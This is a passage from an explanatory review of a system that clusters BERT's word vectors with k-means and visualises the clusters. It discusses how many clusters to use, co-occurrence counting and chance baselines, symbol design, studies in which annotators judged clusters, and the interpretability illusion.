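Position is harder to rule out. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found that a few numbers in BERT's vectors are consistently much larger than the rest, and traced them to the position vectors and a rescaling step called layer normalisation. These numbers would not affect the clusters if they were the same for every word, but any variation in them could strongly affect k-means, which adds up squared differences. Dalvi and colleagues found that 35 of their 1,000 clusters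 consisted almost entirely of words at the start of a sentence. Position may have produced those clusters, though capital letters could also explain them.

A researcher could use the labels to determine how much this matters for the span view. They could count how often two adjacent words share a cluster, and compare that with words five or ten places apart in the same sentence. A general resemblance within sentences should affect both counts. If adjacent words match far more often, the phrases must reflect something more local.

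Recent work with a much larger model suggests that clusters of raw hidden representations mostly follow individual words. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, ran k-means with 64 clusters on vectors from GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems, then merged the clusters into 12 groups. Like Berger, they defined a span as an unbroken run of tokens in one cluster. In their examples, the groups changed at seemingly arbitrary places and largely reflected the tokens themselves. Longer and steadier runs appeared only after Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a small network to compress the vectors into 128 numbers that could be predicted from one token to the next. These runs corresponded to stages of the solution, such as setting up the problem or checking a result. The results suggest that clustering raw vectors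 is a poor way to find structure longer than a few words, though they are weak evidence about BERT because GPT-OSS-20B, like GPT-2, works from left to right.

### Why 50 clusters?

Berger uses 50 clusters in every experiment and does not explain the number. Minimizing the k-means objective is not a way to choose it, because the lowest possible value keeps falling as clusters are added. For the six occurrences of "handle", the lowest value is 116 with one cluster, 8 with two, 5 with three and 0 with six, when every point is its own centre.

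The elbow method finds the number of clusters after which adding more helps little, which in this example is clearly two. Too many clusters can also make the results unstable. With three clusters, the program can split either the nouns or the verbs. Both splits give a sum of exactly 5, so the starting points determine which one the user sees.

Real vectors rarely have such a clear elbow. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) reports that the elbow method produced many clusters with fewer than five words. The silhouette method, which checks whether points are closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one, favoured 10 clusters. The study tried values from 200 to 1,600 and settled on 600. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) reports the same difficulty and uses 1,000 clusters. Both papers report that the number had little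 effect on their conclusions, but those conclusions concern how well the clusters as a whole match known categories. A user of Berger's system looks at individual clusters, which can change a great deal with the number chosen.

The number of clusters mainly controls how specific they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives examples from k-means on a language model's output vectors, with one vector per token instead of one per occurrence. With 10 clusters, one held fragments and stems of words. With 50, one held three-digit numbers, with 1,000 one held economic terms, and with 5,000 one was for bees and honey. Berger's 50 clusters should therefore show broad groups well and fine ones poorly, such as the separate clusters for percentages and sums of money that Dalvi and colleagues found with 1,000.

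Broad clusters can still be meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues asked people whether a cluster would make sense if it were combined with its nearest relative in the tree, and they said yes for 142 of 187 clusters. However, going from 1,000 clusters to 50 means combining about 20 at a time, which is a much harder test. Using more clusters can also work well. Thompson and Mimno tried 50, 100 and 500 clusters and checked whether each cluster's top words also occurred near each other in *New York Times* articles. BERT's clusters did as well as a standard topic model at 50 and 100 clusters and better at 500. But their collections had between 1.2 million and 10.8 million words, whereas dividing Berger's smallest text into 500 clusters would leave only 150 occurrences in each.

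Changing the number of clusters also changes both views, even though BERT stays the same. With a single cluster, every share would be 1 and every sentence would be one long phrase. With more clusters, shares fall and phrases get shorter. If the noun cluster split into one for people and one for objects, each might get three of the six noun uses of "master", and the word's highest share would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. The average chance of a phrase continuing past one word would fall from 2% with 50 clusters to 0.1% with 1,000. A share or phrase length therefore means little unless the reader knows the number of clusters, and comparisons between layers are fair only if each layer has the same number.

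The exact number of clusters matters much less than the rough number. Von Luxburg calls the question of whether a dataset has 100 clusters or 105 "pretty useless". Von Luxburg also points out that k-means breaks long or irregular groups into several compact pieces, so two of Berger's 50 clusters may be halves of one natural group. A sensible check would be to run the system with, say, 25, 50 and 200 clusters and trust the patterns that appear each time.

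The display limits how many clusters are practical. The co-occurrence view has a cell for every ordered pair of clusters, so 50 clusters take 2,500 cells and 1,000 would take a million. Berger lets users show fewer clusters, starting with those that contain the most distinct words. This hides the other clusters without merging them, so a user who wants broader groups has to run k-means again.

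## How does a display show which clusters occur together, and in which sentences?

The membership and span views describe clusters one at a time. Berger's co-occurrence view shows how clusters combine within sentences, for example whether words for buildings tend to follow adjectives. It counts how often a phrase from one cluster comes before a phrase from another and measures how far apart the two phrases are.

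### Filling in the grid

The view is a grid with one row and one column for each cluster. For each pair of phrases, the row is the cluster of the left-hand phrase and the column is the cluster of the right-hand one. Each cell contains a small area chart. Its horizontal axis shows the spacing between the two phrases, which is 1 for neighbours, and its height shows the number of pairs at that spacing.

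We can fill several cells by hand using just the sentence about Glasgow Cathedral from the span view and one more invented sentence. The letters stand for the same clusters as before.

| Position | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The (A, articles) | The (A) |
| 2 | old (B, adjectives) | tower (C) |
| 3 | abbey (C, buildings) | stands (D) |
| 4 | stands (D, verbs) | near (E) |
| 5 | near (E, prepositions) | the (A) |
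| 6 | Glasgow Cathedral (F, names) | old (B) |
| 7 | – | church (C) |

The program counts every pair of phrases in each sentence. "Old" and "abbey" are neighbours, so they add one to row B, column C at spacing 1, and "old church" adds another. The first sentence has 15 pairs and the second has 21, for a total of 36 counts. These are some of the resulting cells.

| Left-hand cluster | Right-hand cluster | Counts |
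|---|---|---|
| A (articles) | B (adjectives) | 2 at spacing 1, 1 at spacing 5 |
| A (articles) | C (buildings) | 1 at spacing 1, 2 at spacing 2, 1 at spacing 6 |
| B (adjectives) | C (buildings) | 2 at spacing 1 |
| C (buildings) | A (articles) | 1 at spacing 3 |
| C (buildings) | C (buildings) | 1 at spacing 5 |
| E (prepositions) | F (names) | 1 at spacing 1 |

The second row reflects a grammatical pattern in which an article comes directly before "tower" but two phrases before "abbey" and "church", because an adjective comes between them. The count at spacing 6 comes from the first and last words of sentence 2, which are unrelated. The program counts such pairs too, so readers have to distinguish real patterns from many accidental ones.

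At spacing 1, the cells on the diagonal, where the row and column are the same cluster, are always zero, whatever the text. This is because the program merges neighbouring phrases from the same cluster into one before counting. "Tower" and "church" can share a diagonal cell only because other phrases separate them.

Measuring distance in phrases keeps long names from obscuring a pattern. "Near Glasgow" and "near Glasgow Cathedral" both have a spacing of 1. But merging can join words that belong to different parts of a sentence. In "The abbey that the monks built stands", "built" and "stands" would form a single phrase if they had the same label, even though they have different subjects.

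### Fitting the clusters on a screen

A grid for 50 clusters has 2,500 cells. Fifty are on the diagonal, and the other 2,450 show each of the 1,225 pairs of clusters in both orders. If the grid were 1,000 pixels wide, each cell would be 20 pixels wide, so a chart of ten spacings inside a cell would have two pixels per spacing. A grid of the same width for 20 clusters would have 400 cells, each 50 pixels wide.

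Showing only the clusters that contain the most different words, as Berger allows, saves space but favours nouns, verbs and names. A cluster of articles may contain thousands of occurrences but only a handful of different words, so it would be among the first hidden. This removes some very common words that occur with almost everything, but also words that mark grammatical patterns. In the example, hiding the articles and prepositions would leave no cell for "the tower" or "near Glasgow Cathedral".

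A display can also leave out weak pairs instead of whole clusters. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoder features, using the text of a textbook. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its response to any token exceeds a threshold set for that feature. The program counts how often two features are present in the same sentence, then links each feature only to its strongest neighbours. It can do the same for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters.

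These graphs ignore order and distance. They would treat "the tower" the same way as a sentence that starts with "tower" and ends with "the". That hardly matters for finding which topics occur together in a chapter, but Berger's grid is much better suited to grammar.

### Symbols instead of colours

Berger cites *How Capacity Limits of Attention Influence Information Visualization Effectiveness* (Haroz and Whitney, 2012) to support using symbols, or glyphs, rather than colours as cluster labels. Haroz and Whitney tested how well people could find a target on a screen, spot an odd item, and judge how many categories there were. Limits on attention strongly affected performance, particularly when people had to notice something unexpected. However, the experiments compared colour with motion, so they give a reason to avoid large numbers of colours but no evidence that symbols work better.

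Later experiments suggest that symbols have similar limits. In *Shape It Up*, Tseng, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed 150 people scatterplots with two to ten categories, each with its own shape, and asked which category was highest on average. With fewer than six categories, a mix of filled and open shapes worked best, and people answered correctly 91.3% of the time. With more categories, unfilled shapes worked best, but accuracy fell to 76.5%. Five common charting tools offer sets of seven to ten shapes. Tseng and colleagues also asked 21 visualisation experts to choose ten shapes each, and found no consistent strategy.

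*Characterizing Visualization Perception with Psychological Phenomena* (Wang, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) tested colours and shapes with up to 15 categories. People did well with fewer than six categories, but with more, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. Accuracy held up better with colour than with shape. On this evidence, replacing colours with shapes doesn't solve the problem of too many categories.

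Symbols are harder to use in a scatterplot than in Berger's grid, however, because a person has to pick out every point with a certain shape from a crowd of others. In the grid, a symbol works more like a row or column heading, and the cell's position already shows which clusters it compares. The symbols are harder to use when someone moves between views, since a symbol beside a sentence may match any of 50 rows. Labelling each cluster with its two or three most common words would make this easier, but those labels would not fit in a row 20 pixels high.

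### Why common clusters look related

Like the span view, the charts show raw counts, so two common clusters will have a high count in their cell even if they are unrelated. Linguists who study word combinations face the same problem. In *Analyzing co-occurrence data*, Gries and Durrant point out that words like "the", "of" and "in" occur with everything because they are frequent. *Using Fisher’s Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) says it is widely recognised that frequency alone cannot separate genuine two-word sequences from those that would occur just as often by chance.

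The solution is again to divide by the count expected by chance, which for a cell at a given spacing is:

expected count = (pairs whose left-hand phrase is in the row's cluster × pairs whose right-hand phrase is in the column's cluster) ÷ all pairs

Gries and Durrant illustrate the calculation with the verb "regard" and the construction "regard something as something". In a collection with 138,664 constructions, "regard" occurred 99 times and the "as" construction 687 times. By chance, they should have occurred together 0.49 times (99 × 687 ÷ 138,664), but they occurred together 80 times, about 163 times the expected number. The association looks much weaker from the raw count, because other verbs accounted for 607 uses of the construction.

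### Why counts fall with distance

Raw counts also fall as the spacing increases, even when the clusters are unrelated, because a sentence of n phrases has n − s pairs at spacing s. A sentence of 20 phrases has 19 pairs at spacing 1, 10 at spacing 10 and one at spacing 19. The chart for two unrelated clusters will therefore slope down to the right, which is easy to mistake for an attraction that weakens with distance.

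The following invented example shows both effects. A book has 5,000 sentences of 20 phrases each. Prepositions make up 12% of the phrases, common nouns 10%, titles such as "Bishop" 1% and personal names 2%. The expected counts are those we would see if each cluster were spread evenly through the sentences.

| Spacing | All pairs | Preposition, then noun: counted | Expected | Ratio | Title, then name: counted | Expected | Ratio |
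|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1.05 | 400 | 19 | 21 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 2,160 | 1,080 | 2.0 | 18 | 18 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 75,000 | 945 | 900 | 1.05 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 600 | 600 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

Dividing each pair's count by the count expected by chance shows which clusters occur together unusually often. At spacing 1, titles come directly before names 21 times as often as expected, while preposition–noun pairs occur almost exactly as often as expected. Raw counts on a shared vertical scale would make the preposition–noun cell look much more important, because it has three times as many pairs.

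This baseline needs a small correction at spacing 1 because neighbouring phrases never share a cluster. The phrase after a preposition must come from the other 88% of phrases, which raises the chance of each other cluster by about 14% (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). With the correction, the 1,200 pairs of prepositions and nouns at spacing 1 are slightly fewer than expected. This fits English, where an article usually comes between the two.

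### Choosing a better measure

Ratios exaggerate rare pairs. If the expected count is 0.02, a single occurrence gives a ratio of 50. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed mutual information as a measure of word association. This measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio and has the same problem. Gries and Durrant note that it often picks out infrequent words that nearly always occur together, such as those in proper names.

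Another common measure, t, divides the difference between the observed and expected counts by the square root of the observed count. The single occurrence has a t of only 0.98. In the invented book, t is about 19 for titles before names at spacing 1 and about 23 for prepositions before nouns at spacing 2. The ratio ranks them in the opposite order (21 and 2.0) because it measures how strong an association is, while t also increases with the number of examples.

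Some researchers require both a minimum count and a minimum mutual information score, for example at least five occurrences and a score of at least 3, which means eight times the expected count. Gries and Durrant warn that such thresholds are practical choices and hardly ever have a theoretical basis. Even so, colouring each cell by its ratio of observed to expected count, and fading cells with few occurrences, would clearly improve on showing raw counts.

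Neither measure shows which cluster depends on the other. Gries and Durrant give the example of "of course", where anyone who sees "course" as the second word can probably guess "of", but "of" could come before almost anything. The same imbalance can occur between clusters. In the invented book, 42% of titles have a name directly after them, but only 21% of names have a title directly before them. Dividing a count by its row total gives the first percentage, and dividing it by its column total gives the second.

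### What a spike within one cell can show

Users of Berger's display can avoid part of the problem by comparing different spacings within one cell. Both clusters are the same size at every spacing, so their size can't explain a spike. Counts generally fall with distance, so distance can't explain a rise either. In the invented book, the count for prepositions and nouns grows from 1,200 at spacing 1 to 2,160 at spacing 2, although fewer pairs are available. The most likely cause is a real pattern, such as "near the tower".

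A fall is harder to interpret. The same cell drops from 945 at spacing 5 to 600 at spacing 10, a decrease of 37%, but the drop in available pairs would by itself reduce it by 33%. Without that baseline, a user might think that prepositions and nouns tend to occur together over long distances.

Sentence length can also produce spikes. If one cluster holds words that begin sentences and another holds words that end them, their chart will peak at the spacing that matches the most common sentence length, even if the words have no other connection. Dividing by the expected count wouldn't fully remove this peak, because the expected count doesn't depend on where phrases appear in a sentence. This is a realistic worry because Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of sentence-opening words in BERT. Counts at large spacings also come only from long sentences, which may differ from short ones in style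 and grammar.

In a large grid, some spikes will occur by chance. If each chart covers ten spacings, the 2,500 cells contain 25,000 counts. If every count had an expected value of 4 and varied independently, about 23 of them would reach 12 or more. A reader scanning for the most striking charts is likely to find some of these, so a threefold excess is weak evidence when the expected count is this small and much stronger evidence when it is 400.

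A real relationship may also produce no spike, because the distance between its parts can vary. A subject can come directly before its verb, as in "the abbey stands", or several words before it, as in "the abbey near the river stands". The relationship is then spread over several spacings and raises the whole chart slightly, which is hard to notice without a baseline. The view is best at finding patterns whose parts are a nearly fixed distance apart.

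### Narrowing the selection

The interaction follows Shneiderman's order (overview first, then zoom and filter, then details on demand), with the grid as the overview. A user can narrow the selection by brushing a range in the membership view or the span view. A purple overlay on the co-occurrence charts then shows how many pairs match the selection. Users complained that the display was complex.

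A membership brush affects every cluster because the words it selects may also occur in other clusters. In the earlier example, where the brush on the noun cluster selects "master", purple counts appear in the noun row for the word's uses as a noun and in the adjective row for its uses as an adjective. A span brush selects phrases of certain lengths from a single cluster, so the overlay appears only in that cluster's row.

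Both filters apply only to the left-hand phrase. Suppose a user wants to know what comes before names of two or more words, and brushes those lengths in the row for names. "Glasgow Cathedral" matches, but it adds nothing to the overlay because it is the last phrase in its sentence. The pair "near" and "Glasgow Cathedral" remains in the ordinary count, mixed with pairs that contain shorter names. If the sentence were "Glasgow Cathedral stands near the old abbey", the phrase would add five purple counts.

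The display is therefore much more useful for finding what follows a selected phrase than what precedes it. A second filter for the right-hand phrase would fix this but make the controls more complicated. Without one, the user has to open the cell for prepositions and names and pick out the longer names by eye.

The overlay also lets readers work around the raw-count problem without extra calculation by the program. For example, a span brush might keep 10% of the phrases in the row for buildings. At spacing 1, 60 of the 600 pairs in the cell for buildings and verbs are purple, as are 40 of the 100 pairs in the cell for buildings and names. The purple area is taller in the first cell, but it makes up only 10% of the pairs, as expected by chance. In the second cell it makes up 40%, so the selected phrases come before names four times as often as expected. Comparing proportions cancels out the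 size of the right-hand cluster and the number of pairs available at that spacing. Readers can do this roughly by eye if the counts are not too small.

### Reading the sentences behind a count

Clicking a cell at a particular spacing opens the sentence view, which lists the sentences that contain matching pairs. Brackets mark the phrases, and glyphs identify their clusters. In Berger's main example, the highlighted phrases describe parts of buildings.

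In the two-sentence example, clicking on articles and buildings at spacing 2 would bring up "The old abbey" and "the old church". A reader could then see that the word between the article and the building was an adjective both times, which the chart does not record. Clicking on spacing 6 would bring up the first and last words of sentence 2, and reading the sentence would make clear that the count was accidental.

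The sentences can also show that one cell contains several patterns. A high count for verbs before names might combine "founded Glasgow" with "visited Columba", where the first name refers to a place and the second to a person. The count might also be high because the author repeats a stock phrase throughout one chapter. In that case, the pattern would come from the book, and a user would need to try another text before concluding anything about BERT.

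Reading every match is impractical when a cell has hundreds, but a reader can check a small random sample instead. If 20 sentences drawn at random from 400 all contain the same construction, the reader can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the 400 do. The first 20 in a list don't support this conclusion if the list follows the order of the book, because they may all come from the opening chapters.

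## What linguistic patterns do the clusters show, and can they be trusted?

Berger demonstrated the display on two books and found clusters of nouns, adjectives and expressions of time. Later researchers asked people to judge hundreds of clusters, and most made sense to them. It is much less clear whether a cluster keeps its meaning outside the text that produced it.

### Nouns and adjectives in a book about cathedrals

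The main demonstration uses *Scottish Cathedrals and Abbeys*, a book from the online library Project Gutenberg, with vectors from BERT's ninth layer. Berger examines one cluster, marked with a square. The user brushes the right-hand end of its membership curve, which selects the words that occur almost only in that cluster. Purple areas mark these words in the co-occurrence grid. When the user clicks on one of the cells, the highlighted words in the sentence view are nouns.

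The user then brushes a lower range of shares on the same curve, which selects words that the square cluster has in common with other clusters. One cell in the grid now has a spike at spacing 1. The sentences behind the spike contain adjectives that can also be nouns, such as "master", followed by nouns.

The selection guarantees part of this result. The brush keeps only words that also occur in the noun cluster, so any adjective that remains must have other uses. The real finding is that BERT's vectors for these words fall into separate groups according to the word's role in the sentence.

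"Adjective" may not be the right name for the second group. Many grammarians would call "master" in "the master mason" a noun that modifies another noun. The cluster might therefore hold words that stand before a noun and describe it, whatever their word class. A user could check this by looking for adjectives in other positions, such as "old" in "the tower is old". If they fall in a different cluster, position matters more than word class.

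The first selection has a different weakness. A word that occurs only once always has a share of 1, so the supposedly context-independent nouns include every such word in the square cluster.

### Time expressions, and what other people found

In the *Moby Dick* demonstration, the user starts in the span view by brushing phrases of two or more words in one cluster's row. Clicking a cell in the grid then brings up sentences in which these phrases are expressions of time.

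An expression like "two days ago" can appear as a single phrase only if all three words are in the same cluster, even though they are different parts of speech. A cluster that produces many such phrases must reflect a subject, in this case time, more than a grammatical class. "Sunday morning" would be weaker evidence, because a cluster of nouns would produce it too. Berger does not count how many of the longer phrases concern time, so the examples could be typical of the cluster or only the most striking ones.

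Three computer science students who explored the system freely found other patterns. One quickly identified nouns and adjectives. Another found dates, words for religion such as "church" and "chapel", and words for buildings such as "monument" and "exterior". A participant who compared layers noticed that in later layers, words were less exclusive to one cluster and phrases varied more in length.

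The observation about layers is probably the most reliable of these. It agrees with Ethayarajh's finding that a word's vectors vary more in the upper layers, and words that occur only once cannot explain the observation. The religious and architectural words are less surprising, since the book is about cathedrals.

The findings fall into five kinds.

| Kind of pattern | Example | Most useful view |
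|---|---|---|
| Grammatical class | Nouns, and adjectives before nouns | Membership view, then the co-occurrence and sentence views |
| Named entity | Dates | Span view |
| Topic | "church" and "chapel"; "monument" and "exterior" | Sentence view |
| Word sense | "master" as a noun and as an adjective | Membership view |
| Phrase | Expressions of time | Span view |

Berger does not report which views the participants used, so the entries for dates and topics list the views best suited to finding them. Topics take the most work to find because no view lists a cluster's words, so the user has to collect them from the sentences.

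The evidence that clusters separate word senses is the weakest. The two uses of "master" differ more in grammar than in meaning. Berger reports no clearer case, such as a split between "choir" as a group of singers and "choir" as a part of a church, which are both nouns. Other work suggests that such cases exist. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) gives examples of clusters that capture different facets of the word "trump", and LayerFlow shows separate groups for senses of "strike".

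### Asking people to judge 279 clusters

Berger's examples show that some clusters are meaningful, but there are too few examples to show how many. Dalvi and colleagues tested this with the same version of BERT. They took 250,000 random sentences from 2018 news articles, about 5 million tokens, and kept about 210,000 of the tokens after discarding function words like "the" and "of", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. Their tree-building method repeatedly merged the two clusters whose combination added least to the sum of squared distances, until 1,000 clusters remained.

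Three annotators examined a random sample of 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's final layer. For each cluster, they saw a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and the sentences the words came from. They marked the cluster as meaningful or not meaningful, or said they could not judge it, and they gave meaningful clusters a label such as "sport: ice hockey". A later step resolved their disagreements. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful. Because the sample was random, the percentage for all 1,000 clusters should be within about four points of this.

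The annotators used 174 different labels. Of these, 152 described meaning, such as baseball players or the 18th and 19th centuries. Another 11 described spelling or form, such as hyphenated words, and 10 described grammatical form, such as superlatives ending in "-est". Only one described position, and it covered words that begin a sentence.

Some clusters revealed associations that researchers would be unlikely to include in a probing dataset. One grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also contained "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that did not mention women. Another grouped names by the region they suggested, even when the sentence gave no information about the person's background. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a loan assessment system should not rely on associations like these.

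The 87.1% is a reasonable estimate of how often people can find something in common among a cluster's words, but the test was generous, since a shared prefix such as "anti" was enough to make a cluster meaningful. Annotators also had instructions to consider meaning before grammar, which helps explain why semantic labels are so common. The clusters contained no function words, whereas Berger clusters every word in the text. The study also had no control in which annotators judged random groups of words.

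Dalvi and colleagues also automatically matched clusters from every layer to existing labels. Clusters of words with shared letter sequences were most common before the first layer, and matches with parts of speech in the middle and upper layers. Matches with WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, were highest at the bottom and fell after the middle, whereas one might expect them to rise if BERT worked out spelling first, then grammar, then meaning. A likely reason is that similar words already have similar stored vectors, and the layers then rearrange the words according to their use in the sentence.

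One of their failed attempts matters for Berger's method. To label words in new sentences, they first assigned each word to the cluster with the nearest average. This was inaccurate, which they blame on clusters with irregular shapes. K-means forms its clusters by the same rule, so it would probably divide some of their groups differently. They switched to a trained classifier, which was right 75% of the time on clusters set aside for testing. They kept only its most confident assignments, which labelled almost a million word occurrences.

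### How much did the annotators agree?

If annotators disagree about which clusters are meaningful, the overall percentage says little about any one cluster. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

These studies measure agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of annotators. It is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than chance.

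Correcting for chance agreement matters here because most answers were yes. Two people who each called a random 87% of clusters meaningful would agree 77.4% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). The observed agreement was 91.7%, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. Dalvi and colleagues report 0.61, which they describe as substantial.

Dalvi and colleagues' kappa of 0.61 is probably too optimistic, because they compared each annotator with the final verdict, not with the other annotators. The verdict came from the annotators' own answers, which makes agreement look higher. Each annotator dissented from it on about 8.3% of clusters. If the verdict always followed the majority, at most one of the three dissented on any cluster, so any two would have disagreed with each other on about 16.6%. Kappa would then be only about 0.27. Dalvi and colleagues do not explain exactly how they settled disagreements,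 so the true figure could be higher than that.

### ConceptX and suggested labels

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform for this kind of annotation. The platform shows each cluster as a word cloud with example sentences, and lets annotators search the web for unfamiliar words. It also suggests labels by checking whether a cluster matches a known category, such as a part of speech. Unlike Berger's display, ConceptX makes a cluster's words visible at a glance, so it is better for naming clusters one at a time. But it has no charts of phrases or co-occurrence, so Berger's is better for studying how clusters combine in sentences.

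Alam and colleagues mention six linguists in their account of the BERT project, while Dalvi and colleagues mention three annotators in theirs.

Alam and colleagues also applied ConceptX to models fine-tuned to classify sentiment or detect hate speech. In the final layers, words with positive and negative associations formed separate clusters. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's clusters even if the texts stay the same.

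Suggested labels save time, but they may also influence annotators. *DECODE* (2026) observed experts as they interpreted a language model's learned features using machine-written explanations. One expert read the explanations before the examples, and they anchored the expert's judgement. Hiding the suggestions until annotators have written their own labels would reduce this risk.

*DECODE* also found a problem that appears only when people compare two features. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Each looked reasonable alone, but comparing them showed that the first covered every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary boundary. Clusters could have the same problem. Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators pairs of neighbouring clusters, but asked whether the two would make sense together. A yes could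 mean either that BERT has a sensible hierarchy of concepts or that the clustering program had split one group for no good reason.

### Clusters in models of computer code

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applied the approach to models trained on computer code. They took 30,000 program snippets, discarded the most frequent tokens, and divided about 310,000 token occurrences into 350 clusters with k-means. Some clusters grouped tokens by spelling, such as variable names ending in "1". Others grouped them by grammar, such as the keywords "public", "private" and "protected", or by purpose, such as the mathematical functions "abs", "max" and "floor".

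In CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) matched a grammatical category of the programming language, under the same 90% threshold that Dalvi and colleagues used. Only about 30% of BERT's clusters matched a part of speech. Programming languages have strict grammars that leave little doubt about a symbol's role, so clusters have much clearer categories to match.

Computer science undergraduates labelled 500 clusters by hand. This was slow, so Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4o write the labels. Early versions of the prompt left out the surrounding code, and the model called "<" an opening bracket where it limited a type. The same ambiguity makes a bare word list unreliable in Berger's setting. A longer prompt with context and worked examples gave better results. Reviewers rated 95.8% of the new labels acceptable, and judged 83.2% of the semantic labels and 38.4% of the syntactic ones better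 than the students' labels.

These figures come from a single expert, according to the appendix, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. They do suggest that labelling no longer has to restrict studies to one layer, as it did for Dalvi and colleagues. But a language model may find a theme in almost any list of words, so a fluent label doesn't prove that a cluster is meaningful. It is reassuring that the process labelled 21 clusters "Unclear Behavioral Role".

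Sharma and colleagues also edited the programs without changing their behavior, and measured how much the clusters changed. They calculated overlap as the number of members shared by two versions of a cluster, divided by the number found in either. Average overlap was about 67% after they renamed variables and as low as 53% after they reordered statements. The clusters are therefore moderately stable, though renaming variables alone can change a third of the combined membership.

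### The interpretability illusion

The most serious objection comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied single neurons, each being one of the 768 numbers in a BERT vector. A common way to interpret a neuron is to look for what the sentences that give it the highest values have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this with neuron 221 in the final layer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, while those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one collection would have found a convincing but incomplete explanation.

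To find out how common this is, they collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and online novels. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of the input. Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences, each set from a single source. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others the top sentences for a random direction, meaning a random weighted mixture of the vector's 768 numbers. The rest contained randomly chosen sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

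| What determined the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Random choice | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

Patterns were far more common for neurons than among random sentences. But they were just as common for random directions, so a consistent pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. The patterns also changed with the source, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

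In the last row of the table, people reported a pattern in 19 of 58 looks at random sentences, or about a third, counting each annotator separately. Somebody exploring a display alone has no second annotator to check their judgment.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, each collection covers only part of the language. Its sentences occupy their own region of BERT's vector space, and a simple classifier could usually tell from a vector which collection it came from. Second, neighbouring vectors tend to have similar meanings. The sentences at the far end of any direction often come from one small neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Third, people see patterns that are not there, and some do so much more readily than others.

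A few patterns do hold in all four collections. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. In any single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across four collections, so some neurons do have a consistent relationship with certain words, but most relationships found in one collection don't hold in all of them.

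### Does the illusion affect clusters?

One of the three explanations for the illusion is less of a problem for clusters. A neuron is a direction, and the illusion arises when people mistake the theme of one neighbourhood for the meaning of the whole direction. A cluster is a neighbourhood, so people can identify a shared theme there without making this mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly allow for such "local concepts", which exist as clusters but have no corresponding direction. Clusters also include all their members, not just the ten most extreme examples, although a user who reads only a few sentences loses this advantage.

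The clusters depend on the dataset because k-means places its 50 centres according to the vectors of the loaded text. With *Scottish Cathedrals and Abbeys*, several centres may go to parts of churches, while a region of the vector space that contains few of the book's words may get none. Words from another book would still have a nearest centre, but they might have little in common with the words that gave the cluster its name. Dalvi and colleagues clustered news text and found clusters for many sports and one for characters from *Game of Thrones*, which a clustering of *Moby Dick* could not produce.

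Berger's demonstrations each use one book, and a footnote says that the main results come from the book about cathedrals. The separation of nouns from adjectives is the pattern most likely to appear in other texts, because every English text contains both and Dalvi and colleagues found grammatical clusters in news articles. The topics are the least likely to recur. A direct test would keep the cluster centres from one book, assign the other book's words to them, and check whether the noun cluster still contains nouns.

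People also tend to see patterns in clusters that have none, and the usual remedy is a control. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) shows why one is needed: property inference, one of the two explanation methods it examined, scored high even on random or corrupted features. An equivalent control for clusters would be to mix in groups of randomly chosen words and have annotators judge all the groups without knowing which are random.

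This comparison has an important gap because Bolukbasi and colleagues used one vector per sentence and left word vectors to future work, whereas Berger uses one vector per word. Word vectors may be less vulnerable, since whether a word is a noun doesn't depend on the collection it comes from. A whole sentence has many more properties that ten examples might share by accident.

### Learned codebooks

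Recent methods replace k-means with a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that a network learns during training. Each hidden representation gets the label of the nearest entry in the list, which still produces clusters. Like the cluster centers in k-means, the entries must be close to the data, but they must also preserve enough information for a second network to rebuild hidden representations from them.

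*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses vectors from one layer to rebuild those of a later one, for example from layer 8 to layer 12 in BERT. This should favour information that the model carries forward. In one example, the word "entertainment" was assigned to an entry dominated by negative film reviews when it came from a negative review, and to one dominated by positive reviews when it came from a positive one.

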